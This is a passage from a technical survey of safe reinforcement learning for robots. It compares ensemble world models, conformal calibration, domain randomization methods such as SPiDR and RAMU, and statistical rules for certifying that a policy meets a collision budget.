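3. Draw five sets of weights. From every state in the sequences, simulate 15 steps under each set, and use two further networks to estimate the return and cost beyond those steps.
4. For each starting state, keep the highest of the five returns and the highest of the five costs.
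5. Improve the policy on the kept returns, minus a penalty that depends on how far the kept costs exceed the budget. Raise the price of cost if they do exceed it, and lower it otherwise.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a hundred times, then run the next episode.

Optimizing the highest return among the plausible models encourages the policy to try actions that might yield high returns, and using the highest cost helps keep it from violating the constraint. Yarden As and colleagues assume that this set of models contains the true one.

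LAMBDA was tested on six tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots move among obstacles. The budget was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

| Task | Final return | Final cost | Average cost per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
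| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA's final policies met the budget in all six tasks. None of the three model-free methods in the comparison did. But LAMBDA's average cost during training was over 25 in every task except PointPush1, where the robot hardly learned to push the box because the box hid the goal. A version that averaged over the five draws, instead of taking the highest return and cost, found policies that were less safe and had lower returns.

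As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, aimed to meet the budget during training as well. Their method, CERL, uses an ensemble and replaces the price on cost with a barrier. Written for a return to be maximised, the objective is

$$J(\pi) + \eta \log\Big(d - \max_k C_k(\pi)\Big),$$

where $C_k(\pi)$ is the cost that member $k$ predicts and $\eta$ sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm falls without limit as the worst member's cost approaches $d$. An optimiser that starts with a safe policy and takes small enough steps therefore never crosses the boundary, as the ensemble estimates it.

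On three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles and five random seeds each, CERL stayed within the budget throughout training, while LAMBDA took about 1.5 million steps to come within it. LAMBDA ended with a slightly better policy in one task. CERL changed both the uncertainty estimate and the optimiser, so the comparison can't separate their effects, though CERL's designers consider the optimiser crucial. They also concede that the method's assumptions are hard to verify, including that the starting policy is safe and that the model set contains the true model.

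### What the worst of five members can promise

Suppose the members really were independent draws from the exact posterior, and that the policy was fixed beforehand. In a Bayesian analysis, the true cost is one more draw from the same distribution. Each of the $K+1$ costs is then equally likely to be the largest, so the worst of the $K$ members bounds the true cost with probability

$$\frac{K}{K+1}.$$

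For five members this is 83%. A bound with 95% probability takes 19 members, and one with 99% takes 99.

These probabilities are averages over possible ensembles. The worst of five draws covers less than 95% of the posterior in $0.95^5 = 77\%$ of ensembles. Covering at least 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 draws, the number calculated earlier for checking a fixed policy. A bound based on the ensemble's mean and spread also needs a correction for the small sample. With five draws from a normal posterior, the mean plus 1.64 sample standard deviations gives only a 90% bound, and a 95% bound takes 2.34.

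Searching over policies weakens this check, as it does the check on 59 models. If each of ten policies independently has a 20% posterior probability of exceeding the budget, the probability that at least one stays within budget on all five ensemble members is 98%. LAMBDA makes such a pass less likely by drawing new weights at every update, whereas a trained ensemble keeps the same few members throughout.

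### Why the members are not posterior draws

Resampling the log does not reproduce a posterior, even when the networks learn perfectly. Suppose each of five members learns the exact collision rate in its own resample of 100 logged crossings of the corridor. If the true collision probability is 0.051, just over the budget of 0.05, all five members predict a rate within budget in 26% of logs. Five exact draws from the posterior with a uniform prior would all be within budget in 11% of logs. If the log contains no collisions, every member predicts zero, so there is no disagreement between them.

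Ensemble members also have the same omissions when they share a design. If the networks don't receive the level of crowding as an input, they all average over it, and adding members won't reveal the mistake. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, makes this point by distinguishing noise, uncertainty about parameters and inadequacy of the model itself. Disagreement between members measures at most the uncertainty about parameters. In many ensembles, the members also share some of their weights. In the five-member model that Singh examined, 89% of each member's parameters were shared by all five.

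Training pushes the ensemble members to agree on the logged transitions, but the usual loss does not make them disagree elsewhere. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore explicitly assumes that predictions differ more where data are lacking. Predictions far from the data can also look normal. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model of a simulated car on images that never showed it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model simulated a drive into that region, it showed the car jumping to a safe place. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar would miss this error, so Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty about the transition from a given state and action.

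Optimisation favours policies that benefit from model errors. Penalising disagreement between ensemble members steers the policy away from regions where their predictions differ, but not from regions where they all make the same error.

### How large are the errors compared with the spread?

Singh measured this for RWM-U, a published ensemble model of a four-legged robot that uses disagreement among its members as a penalty on reward. If prediction errors were normal with a standard deviation equal to the ensemble's spread, 68% of them would be smaller than the spread. In the released model, 16% of errors were smaller than the spread at the first step, and 4.6% were over the first 100 steps. Reaching 68% would have required multiplying the spread by 6.6 for one step and by 31 for 100 steps.

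Part of the growth occurs because, at each simulated step, the released code gives every member the average of all their predictions as the next input, so the members cannot drift apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them the same way on 20 unseen stretches of data. Coverage was 42% for five members with shared weights and 48% for three independently trained networks.

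The members' predicted $\sigma$ was even less reliable, because the code does not use the usual loss. It draws a prediction from the member's normal distribution and takes the squared error, whose expected value is

$$(\mu - s')^2 + \sigma^2.$$

This is lowest at $\sigma = 0$, no matter how random the environment is. At the first step, the error was 1,827 times the predicted $\sigma$. The penalty in RWM-U does not use $\sigma$, but a constraint that relied on $\sigma$ would have almost no margin.

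Singh's data come from one robot with one gait, and RWM-U's designers never claimed the spread was a calibrated interval. Singh trained no policies, so the study measures errors in predicted states, not constraint violations. The LAMBDA and CERL experiments measure violations but attach no confidence level to the constraint, so none of the three compares a violation rate with a stated probability. *HopCast* (2025) notes that a miscalibrated model can make a planner either too optimistic or too conservative, so the size of the miscalibration alone does not determine the effect on safety.

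### Rescaling the spread on held-out data

A direct repair is to hold out some episodes, compare the errors in them with the spread, and enlarge the spread accordingly. Split conformal prediction does this with a guarantee. The user computes the largest ratio of error to spread in each of $n$ held-out episodes, then multiplies future spreads by the

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil\text{-th smallest}$$

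of these ratios. If a new episode is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its errors all stay within the enlarged spread with probability at least $1-\alpha$. As with Guo's 19 corridors, a 95% guarantee takes at least 19 episodes. Steps within one episode depend on each other, so a thousand of them still count as a single episode.

Singh fitted a separate factor for each prediction length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. The share of errors within one spread came close to 68% at every length. But over 100 steps, only 84% were within two spreads, compared with 95% for a normal distribution, because large errors were too common. A safety margin depends on these large errors. On episodes that a model had not seen in training, coverage over 100 steps was 67% when Singh pooled all the tests, but across all prediction lengths only 72 of 180 individual tests came close to the target.

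In their method UNISafe, Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set a threshold on an ensemble's disagreement, and they treat any transition above it as a possible failure. They measure disagreement as the entropy of the members' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions, which removes most of the disagreement due to noise. A safety filter then overrides actions that would lead to a known failure or to a transition above the threshold.

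The threshold is calibrated on trajectories like those in the training data so that, with high probability, a new trajectory of this kind has only a small share of its transitions above it. This limits false alarms but does not limit how many real hazards the filter misses. In a simulated driving task, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states, but raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

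UNISafe still reduced failures in a simulated task where a robot arm pulls a block from a stack. The arm failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter that ignored model uncertainty and in 20% with UNISafe. Failures fell to 18% when the filter used the plain variance of the ensemble members' means, but 28% of runs then ended in neither success nor failure, compared with 8% for UNISafe. Seo and colleagues state that they provide no guarantee for the whole system, and that predictions can be wrong even for transitions that the threshold accepts.

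### When the policy changes after calibration

Exchangeability fails when the robot updates its policy, because a new policy visits different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold computed from one policy's data is therefore not directly valid for the next.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) tested a car near a pedestrian who reacts to it. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and stays outside a tube around the prediction, which should contain the real path with 90% probability. When they recalibrated the tube after each episode but ignored the change in the car's policy, the tube's coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes. The experiment concerns predictions about another agent, but a change of policy can break the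 calibration of a dynamics ensemble for the same reason.

Their remedy adds a margin to the calibrated radius $q_j$ before the next episode:

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|.$$

The constant $\beta$ bounds how far the pedestrian's path can move when the car's policy changes by a given amount. With this margin, coverage stayed at the target. The margin also slows learning. In a second study, with quadcopters, the calibrated radius after the first episode was 1.31 m, but the rule only allowed a reduction from 8 m to 3.82 m, and reaching about 1 m took several more episodes. Every rule tested in that study avoided all collisions, including those without the margin, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The guarantee needs a valid $\beta$, which is as hard to obtain for a complex system as the Lipschitz constants in distributionally robust bounds.

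One alternative reweights the calibration data to resemble what the new policy will encounter. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that the required density ratios are hard to estimate in high dimensions. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the threshold as new errors arrive. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that such methods guarantee coverage only on average over time, so coverage can be poor for a period before the threshold corrects.

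Some changes reduce coverage only slightly. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that how much coverage its learned warning region loses depends only on how much the distribution of error states shifts. Starting a robot further from the obstacles, for example, may leave that distribution almost unchanged.

### Ranking risk without valid probabilities

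Disagreement between an ensemble's members can be useful even if it is too large or too small overall, as long as it is larger where the errors are larger. In RWM-U, the rank correlation between disagreement and error over 100 steps was 0.90. Disagreement also ranked errors better than the number of simulated steps did, and counting steps needs no ensemble. This is good evidence for using disagreement to decide where to stop a simulation, collect more data or hand control to a fallback policy.

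If the ensemble's spread is too small by a constant factor, the user can compensate by raising the penalty's weight, so a penalty needs little more than a correct ranking of uncertainty. In RWM-U, the factor grows with the length of the prediction, so no single weight corrects it. A budget is more demanding because the planner compares the predicted cost with a fixed number. Doubling every predicted cost leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but can change which of them appear safe.

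An operator can use the ensemble to choose a candidate policy, then run real trials to bound its collision probability. In the corridor, 59 new crossings without a collision would show with 95% confidence that this probability is at most 0.05, however badly calibrated the ensemble was. The operator has to fix the policy before the trials and accept the risk of running them.

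## Does domain randomization make constraints hold on the real system?

An ensemble learns its candidate models from logged data, but an engineer with a physics simulator can create candidates directly by varying parameters such as friction, mass or motor strength. Domain randomization trains one policy across many such variants, in the hope that a policy that copes with all of them will also cope with the real robot. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes an early version from 1995 that added random noise to sensors and actuators during learning. Current methods vary the simulator's parameters instead.

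### A prior that training never updates

The engineer first chooses a distribution $\mu$ over the simulator's parameters $\xi$. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws a value of $\xi$, which fixes the transition model $P_\xi$ for that episode. The policy runs in this environment, and the algorithm improves it using data from all the environments together. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, extend the procedure to a cost budget by averaging the cost in the same way as the return:

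$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_{P_\xi}(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{P_\xi}(\pi)\big] \le d.$$

They describe $\mu$ as a prior for the unknown parameters of the real system. The constraint is therefore a posterior average before any data are observed. As with any average over models, harmless environments can offset a dangerous one.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot brakes in front of obstacles, and the engineer draws the friction coefficient $\xi$ uniformly between 0.4 and 0.9. Under some policy, the robot never collides if $\xi$ is at least 0.5, and below that it collides with probability $4(0.5-\xi)$ per run. A collision costs 1, and the budget for expected cost per run is 0.05. One fifth of the range is below 0.5, with an average cost of 0.2 there, so the overall average is 0.04 and the policy satisfies the constraint. If the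 real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.42, the expected cost is 0.32, more than six times the budget.

A single collision on the real floor would rule out every friction of 0.5 or more. Updating by Bayes' rule would then raise the average cost from 0.04 to 0.27, and the policy would fail the constraint. In domain randomization, the distribution $\mu$ stays uniform even after the collision, unless the engineer changes it.

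### When averaging is enough for reward

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studies when the policy with the best average return also does well on the real system. It assumes that the real system is one of the simulated environments and that the policy can remember its history. The problem is then a Bayes-adaptive MDP with initial belief $\mu$, so the policy can infer the friction during a run even though $\mu$ never changes.

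Their proof starts from a short argument. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely simulators, and some policy loses at most $K$ in each of them compared with the best policy for that simulator. The randomized policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most $K$. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any one simulator is at most $MK$. What remains is to find a policy with a small $K$. For runs of $H$ steps, Chen and colleagues obtain a loss of order

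$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)},$$

where $D$ bounds the average time the agent needs to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero in long runs. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one state-action pair, the loss grows only with a power of $\log H$, because a policy can visit the telling pairs, identify the environment and act optimally from then on.

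The argument is much weaker for a cost constraint. Costs are not negative, so an average of at most $d$ limits the real cost only to $Md$. With 20 simulators and a budget of 0.05, that limit is 1. For a continuous range, the same reasoning gives

$$C_{P^*}(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{d}{\mu(N_\epsilon)} + L\epsilon,$$

where $N_\epsilon$ is the set of parameters within $\epsilon$ of the real ones and $L$ is how fast the cost changes with the parameters. For the robot on the floor with friction 0.42, taking $\epsilon = 0.01$ gives 1.29, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

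Requiring $D$ to be finite also excludes many safety problems, such as those where a robot can fall down a staircase and can't get back to where it was. Chen and colleagues show that without a finite $D$, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$. Identifying the environment may also be dangerous, as it was for the delivery robot that could find out whether a floor was slippery only by crossing it.

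*Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists two later theoretical results. Fujinami and coauthors showed that domain randomization has the best possible asymptotic sample efficiency for linear systems, and Fickinger and coauthors proved that an offline, data-based version is statistically consistent.

### Giving the worst environments more weight

A user who finds the average too lenient can constrain the CVaR of the cost over environments instead. This is equivalent to protecting the policy against a wrong $\mu$, within limits:

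$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta\big(C_{P_\xi}(\pi)\big) = \max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[w(\xi)\,C_{P_\xi}(\pi)\big], \qquad 0 \le w(\xi) \le \tfrac1\delta, \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}[w(\xi)] = 1.$$

The weight $w$ turns $\mu$ into another distribution over the same parameters. To maximize the average cost, an adversary gives the maximum weight $1/\delta$ to the highest-cost environments until the average weight reaches 1. At that point the worst fraction $\delta$ of environments has all the weight, so the result is the average cost over that fraction. With $\delta = 1$, every weight must equal 1, so ordinary domain randomization allows no reweighting.

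For the friction range, the identity gives these values:

| Worst fraction $\delta$ | Highest weight | Average cost after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.35 |

Of these values, the policy passes only with $\delta = 1$. Suppose the robot slows down, so that collisions occur only below a friction of 0.435, with probability $4(0.435-\xi)$. Its average cost over the worst tenth of environments is then 0.049, which meets the budget. Its cost on the real floor is 0.06, which is still slightly too high. This can happen because CVaR averages over the worst tenth, so lower costs in some of those environments can offset higher costs in others.

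Another way to limit the weights is to cap their KL divergence from their starting values. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) does this while training on a finite set of simulators. Simulators in which the current policy does badly receive exponentially more weight. Putting all the weight on one of 20 equally likely simulators requires a divergence of $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, so a smaller limit always leaves some weight on the others. The method protects the return but has no cost constraint.

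### What no reweighting can reach

Reweighting a distribution cannot add conditions that have zero probability under it. If friction is randomized between 0.4 and 0.9, no reweighting will include a wet floor with friction 0.3, where the slower robot collides with probability 0.54. A wider range would cover the wet floor, but only if the engineer anticipated it. According to *Physical AI* (2026), even methods that adapt the range automatically are limited to the parameters chosen for randomization.

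A wider range also doesn't help with effects the simulator lacks. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a simple model that ignores the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it with a model that includes them. They widened the range of the throttle parameter in steps, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but policies trained with ordinary domain randomization exceeded the constraint budget at every width.

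They also construct a case in which domain randomization fails for every choice of $\mu$. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which may lead to a state where every later step has reward 1 and cost 1. In all the simulators, the first action leads there with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.5. On the real system, both probabilities are 0.05 higher. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the budget is 4.95, which is the simulated cost of the first action. The policy trained with domain randomization therefore chooses the first action, whose real cost is 5.4. The second action would have stayed within the budget. Using CVaR instead of the average leads to the same unsafe choice because the simulators are identical.

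### RAMU

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) introduced RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty) for problems with a cost budget. RAMU is the risk-measure method that Queeney and colleagues compared with their transport perturbations. Like a Bayesian risk MDP, it applies a risk measure such as CVaR over models in every planning update, but it draws the models from a distribution $\mu$ that the user chooses, not from a posterior. The cost update gives more weight to models with high costs, and the return update to models with low returns.

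Their equivalence theorem states that constraining the resulting cost is the same as constraining the worst average cost over a set of reweightings of $\mu$, chosen separately for each state and action. For CVaR, the set contains every reweighting that scales probabilities by at most $1/\delta$. Return and cost each have their own worst reweighting. The algorithm doesn't need to search for the worst distribution, because computing the risk measure already gives the worst average.

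Like the Bayesian risk MDP, RAMU wrongly treats the model as if it were redrawn at every step. For the robot in the rubble, the true average cost is 54.6, but using a plain average as the risk measure gives a lower cost, and using CVaR over the worst half gives 100. The user's choice of risk measure therefore also has to make up for this error.

RAMU collects data in one training environment. For each recorded transition, it creates five alternative next states using the same kind of percentage change as the transport perturbations, but it draws the change for each coordinate at random between −20% and 20%. It then predicts the cost for each alternative and averages the five costs, weighting them by rank. With the risk measure used in the experiments, the highest cost gets 46% of the weight and the lowest gets 6%.

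Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on the same five control tasks, and with the same budget, that they used to test the transport perturbations. Each test varied one physical parameter, such as the length of a pole. Reward and cost are again relative to standard constrained learning, which stayed within budget in 51% of cases.

| Training method | Within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
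| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization over the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization over another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary takes 5% of training actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Domain randomization did well when its training range was the middle half of the test range, but most of the benefit disappeared when training varied the pole's mass and the test varied the pole's length. RAMU used no information about which parameter would change. Perturbing the transitions accounted for most of its improvement over standard learning, and risk aversion added another six percentage points. Training with an adversary produced policies that were about as safe, but the adversary's interference during training could be dangerous on real hardware. With five trained policies per task, differences of a few points are weak evidence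 for ranking the methods.

### The bound behind SPiDR

SPiDR (sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization), whose lead author also led the work on LAMBDA, keeps the average over $\mu$ but adds a penalty to the cost. The penalty depends on how far the simulators are from reality, so unlike a reweighting it can in principle cover a real system outside the range. Let $W_\xi(s,a)$ be the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions of simulator $\xi$ and the real system, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the policy's real future cost. The bound follows in three steps:

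1. For one simulator, the difference between real and simulated cost equals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times an average one-step error. That error is the difference in expected real future cost when the next state comes from reality instead of the simulator. The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator.
2. Each one-step error is at most $L\,W_\xi(s,a)$, because moving probability a given distance changes the expected future cost by at most $L$ times that distance.
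3. Averaging over the simulators gives

$$C_{P^*}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{P_\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu_\xi}\big[W_\xi(s,a)\big],$$

where $\nu_\xi$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state and action in simulator $\xi$.

Averaging over simulated visits is useful because the planner can produce them without the robot. It also means that a gap matters only in states the policy visits, so the policy can reduce the second term by avoiding states that the simulator represents badly. The bound still requires a very small gap. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$ and a distance of 0.0005 everywhere, the second term is 0.0495, almost the whole budget of 0.05.

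As and colleagues turn the second term into a penalty on each step:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\max_\xi W_\xi(s,a).$$

The safety theorem states that any policy whose average penalised cost over the simulators is at most $d$ has a real cost of at most $d$. This follows because the maximum over $\xi$ is at least the distance for any one simulator, so the penalised cost is at least the right-hand side of the bound. The penalty is larger than the proof needs. Summing a per-step penalty over a discounted run already supplies a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma L \max_\xi W_\xi(s,a)$ would be enough. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the stated penalty is 100 times that size, and a planner who used it as stated might find no feasible policy.

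### What the algorithm computes instead

Neither $L$ nor $W_\xi(s,a)$ is known without data from the real system, so SPiDR replaces the whole penalty with $\lambda v(s,a)$, where the user chooses the constant $\lambda$. It computes $v(s,a)$ by drawing $n$ simulators from $\mu$, generating a next state from $(s,a)$ with each one, and summing the variances of the next state's coordinates across simulators. The rest of the training is unchanged, so the method works with ordinary algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning.

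The theorem applies to the algorithm only if $\lambda v$ is at least as large as the true penalty. As and colleagues prove the weaker result that, with high probability, the largest distance $\max_\xi W_\xi(s,a)$ is at most the sum of a multiple of $v(s,a)$, a multiple of a number $\varepsilon$, and a sampling error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The number $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the real system, and of each simulator, from the average simulator. Drawing more simulators shrinks the sampling error but not the $\varepsilon$ term. In a room 10 m across, their formula makes the $\varepsilon$ term at least 13 cm for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, compared with a tolerance of less than a millimetre in the example above. The assumption about $\varepsilon$ also fails if the real robot can reach a state that the average simulator gives zero probability, because the divergence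 is then infinite.

Their assumptions keep $v$ above a positive minimum, so a large enough $\lambda$ would cover the remaining terms too. But that $\lambda$ depends on $L$, $\varepsilon$ and the minimum of $v$, and simulation alone is not enough to determine $\varepsilon$ or the real cost function's $L$. If the simulators are deterministic and make the same wrong prediction, $v$ is zero and no value of $\lambda$ helps. The scaling is also awkward, because halving the distances between the predictions divides $v$ by four. Randomness within each simulator also raises $v$, even when the simulator models it correctly.

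In practice, As and colleagues choose $\lambda$ partly on the robot. They estimate the typical size of $v$ in simulation and pick a range of $\lambda$ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost. On the real system, they start with the largest value and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the first value is large enough, the first deployment is safe without real data. Later policies perform better but depend on real trials, and choosing the lowest $\lambda$ whose trials look safe risks the optimizer's curse.

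### Tests on two robots and six simulated tasks

The first robot was a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its collision cost grew with its kinetic energy. The second was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that followed velocity commands and received a cost of 1 for every step in which a joint was near the end of its range. Each car policy had five trials, and each Go1 policy had ten.

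On both robots, ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR met it in both settings. The same happened on the Go1 with a different learning algorithm. SPiDR's reward on the Go1 fell about as much from simulation to reality as domain randomization's did. On the car, SPiDR performed better because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot the goal.

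RAMU, with its default settings and a single training environment, followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial without falling. This comparison is weak evidence about risk measures in general, since RAMU had no randomized environments to learn from, and As and colleagues note that a user could combine the two approaches. If one policy completes ten trials without a fall, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability of falling is below 26%.

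Training with a smaller budget of 7.5 or 0 lowered the real cost on the car but did not bring it within the real budget. With a budget of 0, the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A smaller budget also applies equally to all states, whereas SPiDR's penalty is highest where predictions are sensitive to the parameters. In the pole swing-up task, for example, the penalty peaks near the upright position, where a small push determines which way the pole falls.

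The simulated tests used six tasks and five random seeds. The test environments either varied parameters that had been fixed in training or, for the race car, used the more realistic tyre model. SPiDR stayed within budget in all six tasks, while domain randomization and training in a single environment exceeded it in all six. In the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of simulators used to compute $v$, eight were enough to stay within budget, and using up to 32 added little training time.

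They also checked whether the penalty was large enough. In all six tasks, the average of $\lambda v$ over the policy's visits exceeded the difference between the training and test costs, though only slightly for a walking humanoid. This supports using the variance as a practical substitute. The check requires the test cost, which they could measure because the test environment was another simulator. An operator about to deploy a robot for the first time does not have that measurement.

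### Testing a simulated policy on real data

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee is relative to an assumed uncertainty set and does not certify a particular policy in the actual environment. Their method, Dejavu, uses the simulator only to propose a new policy $\tilde\pi$. A policy $\pi$ already known to be safe keeps running on the real system, and its data decide whether $\tilde\pi$ may replace it:

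$$C_{P^*}(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{P^*,\pi}\bigg[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigg(\prod_{i\le t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\pi(a_i|s_i)}\bigg) c_t\bigg].$$

The product gives more weight to runs that the new policy would produce more often. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel, and the formula needs no model of the environment.

Suppose the current policy drives fast in 20% of corridor crossings and the new one would do so in 40%. In 100 crossings under the current policy, 20 were fast, and two of those ended in a collision. All the slow crossings were safe. Each fast crossing has a weight of 2, so the estimated cost of the new policy is $2 \times 2/100 = 0.04$. That is within a budget of 0.05, but the estimate relies on only 20 fast crossings. A 95% upper bound on the collision probability of a fast crossing is 0.28, which would give the new policy a cost of 0.11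 even if slow crossings were always safe.

Dejavu approves a new policy only when an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the budget. The bound is valid at every sample size simultaneously, so the operator can check it after each batch of data and stop as soon as it passes. To cover an unlimited series of updates, the simplest version divides the total error probability $\alpha$ among the tests, with $\alpha/2$ for the first, $\alpha/6$ for the second, $\alpha/12$ for the third and so on. A poor simulator leads to rejected policies and longer data collection but does not weaken the guarantee.

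The guarantee holds only if the new policy is not trained or chosen using the data that test it, and if the weights have a known upper limit. If the new policy's actions are 10% more likely at every step, the weight after 100 steps is about 13,800, and a bound that allows for such weights needs an enormous amount of data. Tangri and Calliess cap the weights and penalise new policies during training for departing from the current one. If the cap takes effect, it makes the estimated cost too low, so an unsafe policy could pass the test. An average weight below 1 after capping indicates that this has happened.

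Dejavu also needs a safe policy to start with, so it cannot be used to approve a robot's first deployment unless someone has already verified that policy. Tangri and Calliess see it as a complement to methods such as SPiDR, which can supply candidate policies for it to test.

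## How much performance does each approach give up for its coverage?

In the corridor, the performance given up for coverage depends on how much caution the user builds into a rule, and hardly at all on whether the rule comes from a posterior or an ambiguity set. Each rule in the table uses 100 logged crossings and deploys the crossing policy if the collision probability it computes is at most 0.05. A good rule rarely deploys the policy when the true probability is 0.051, just over the budget, and often deploys it when the true probability is 0.01.

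| Rule | Most collisions allowed | Deploys at 0.051 (unsafe) | Deploys at 0.01 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 4 | 42% | 99.7% |
| Posterior 95% quantile, Beta(1,49) prior | 2 | 11% | 92% |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.03 | 2 | 11% | 92% |
| Posterior 95% quantile, uniform prior | 1 | 3.4% | 74% |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) 95% bound | 1 | 3.4% | 74% |
| Posterior CVaR over the worst 5%, uniform prior | 0 | 0.5% | 37% |
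| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.042 | 0 | 0.5% | 37% |
| Posterior mean and variance (moment rule), uniform prior | never deploys | 0% | 0% |
| Hoeffding 95% bound | never deploys | 0% | 0% |

If crossing earns 2 and a longer route earns 1, the average reward in the safe corridor is 1.92 with the optimistic prior, 1.74 with the exact bound and 1 with the Hoeffding bound.

The moment rule takes the posterior mean plus 4.36 posterior standard deviations. After 100 crossings without a collision this is 0.052, so the rule narrowly refuses, and five more safe crossings would be enough. If the operator assumes that the posterior has a single peak, the multiplier drops to 2.81 and the rule deploys after a log without collisions. Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.122 to the observed rate, whatever that rate is. It needs 600 crossings without a collision, whereas the exact bound needs 59. (The $L_1$ ball,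 which also guards against errors in the other direction, needs 877.)

Every rule here that ever deploys does so based on a limit on the number of collisions. The optimistic prior and the radius of 0.03 set the same limit, so they give the same decision rule, although one operator would justify it as 49 imaginary safe crossings and another as a tolerance of three percentage points. Neither family can avoid the trade-off, because by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other rule based on these crossings deploys more often when the collision probability is 0.01 without a higher error rate when it is 0.051.

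When the log grows to 1,000 crossings, the exact bound allows 38 collisions and the optimistic prior allows 40, but a fixed radius of 0.03 allows only 20. If the true collision probability is 0.03, which is well within budget, the exact bound permits deployment for 94% of logs, the prior for 97% and the fixed radius for about 3%. The fixed radius, which was too small for 100 crossings, is too large for 1,000 unless the operator also wants it to cover a change between the log and deployment.

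### How the margins grow

In larger problems, many bounds must hold at once, such as one for each state. The usual method divides $\delta$ equally among them. The table gives the resulting margin for each bound, in standard deviations, for $\delta = 0.05$.

| Bounds that must hold together | Normal posterior | Only mean and variance known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 32 |
| 250 | 3.5 | 71 |
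| 10,000 | 4.4 | 447 |

For $m$ bounds, the normal margin grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log(m/\delta)}$, and the moment-based margin, which assumes nothing about the tails, grows roughly as $\sqrt{m/\delta}$. The moment-based margin is about 2.7 times as large as the normal margin for one bound and about 100 times as large for ten thousand.

The number of states also enters through the factor $2^S$ in the Hoeffding radius. Petrik and Russell isolate this effect with a set that assumes the states have a known order of value, as when danger rises steadily towards a cliff. Only about $S$ of the $2^S$ groups of next states then matter, and the radius becomes

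$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{S^2A}{\delta}}.$$

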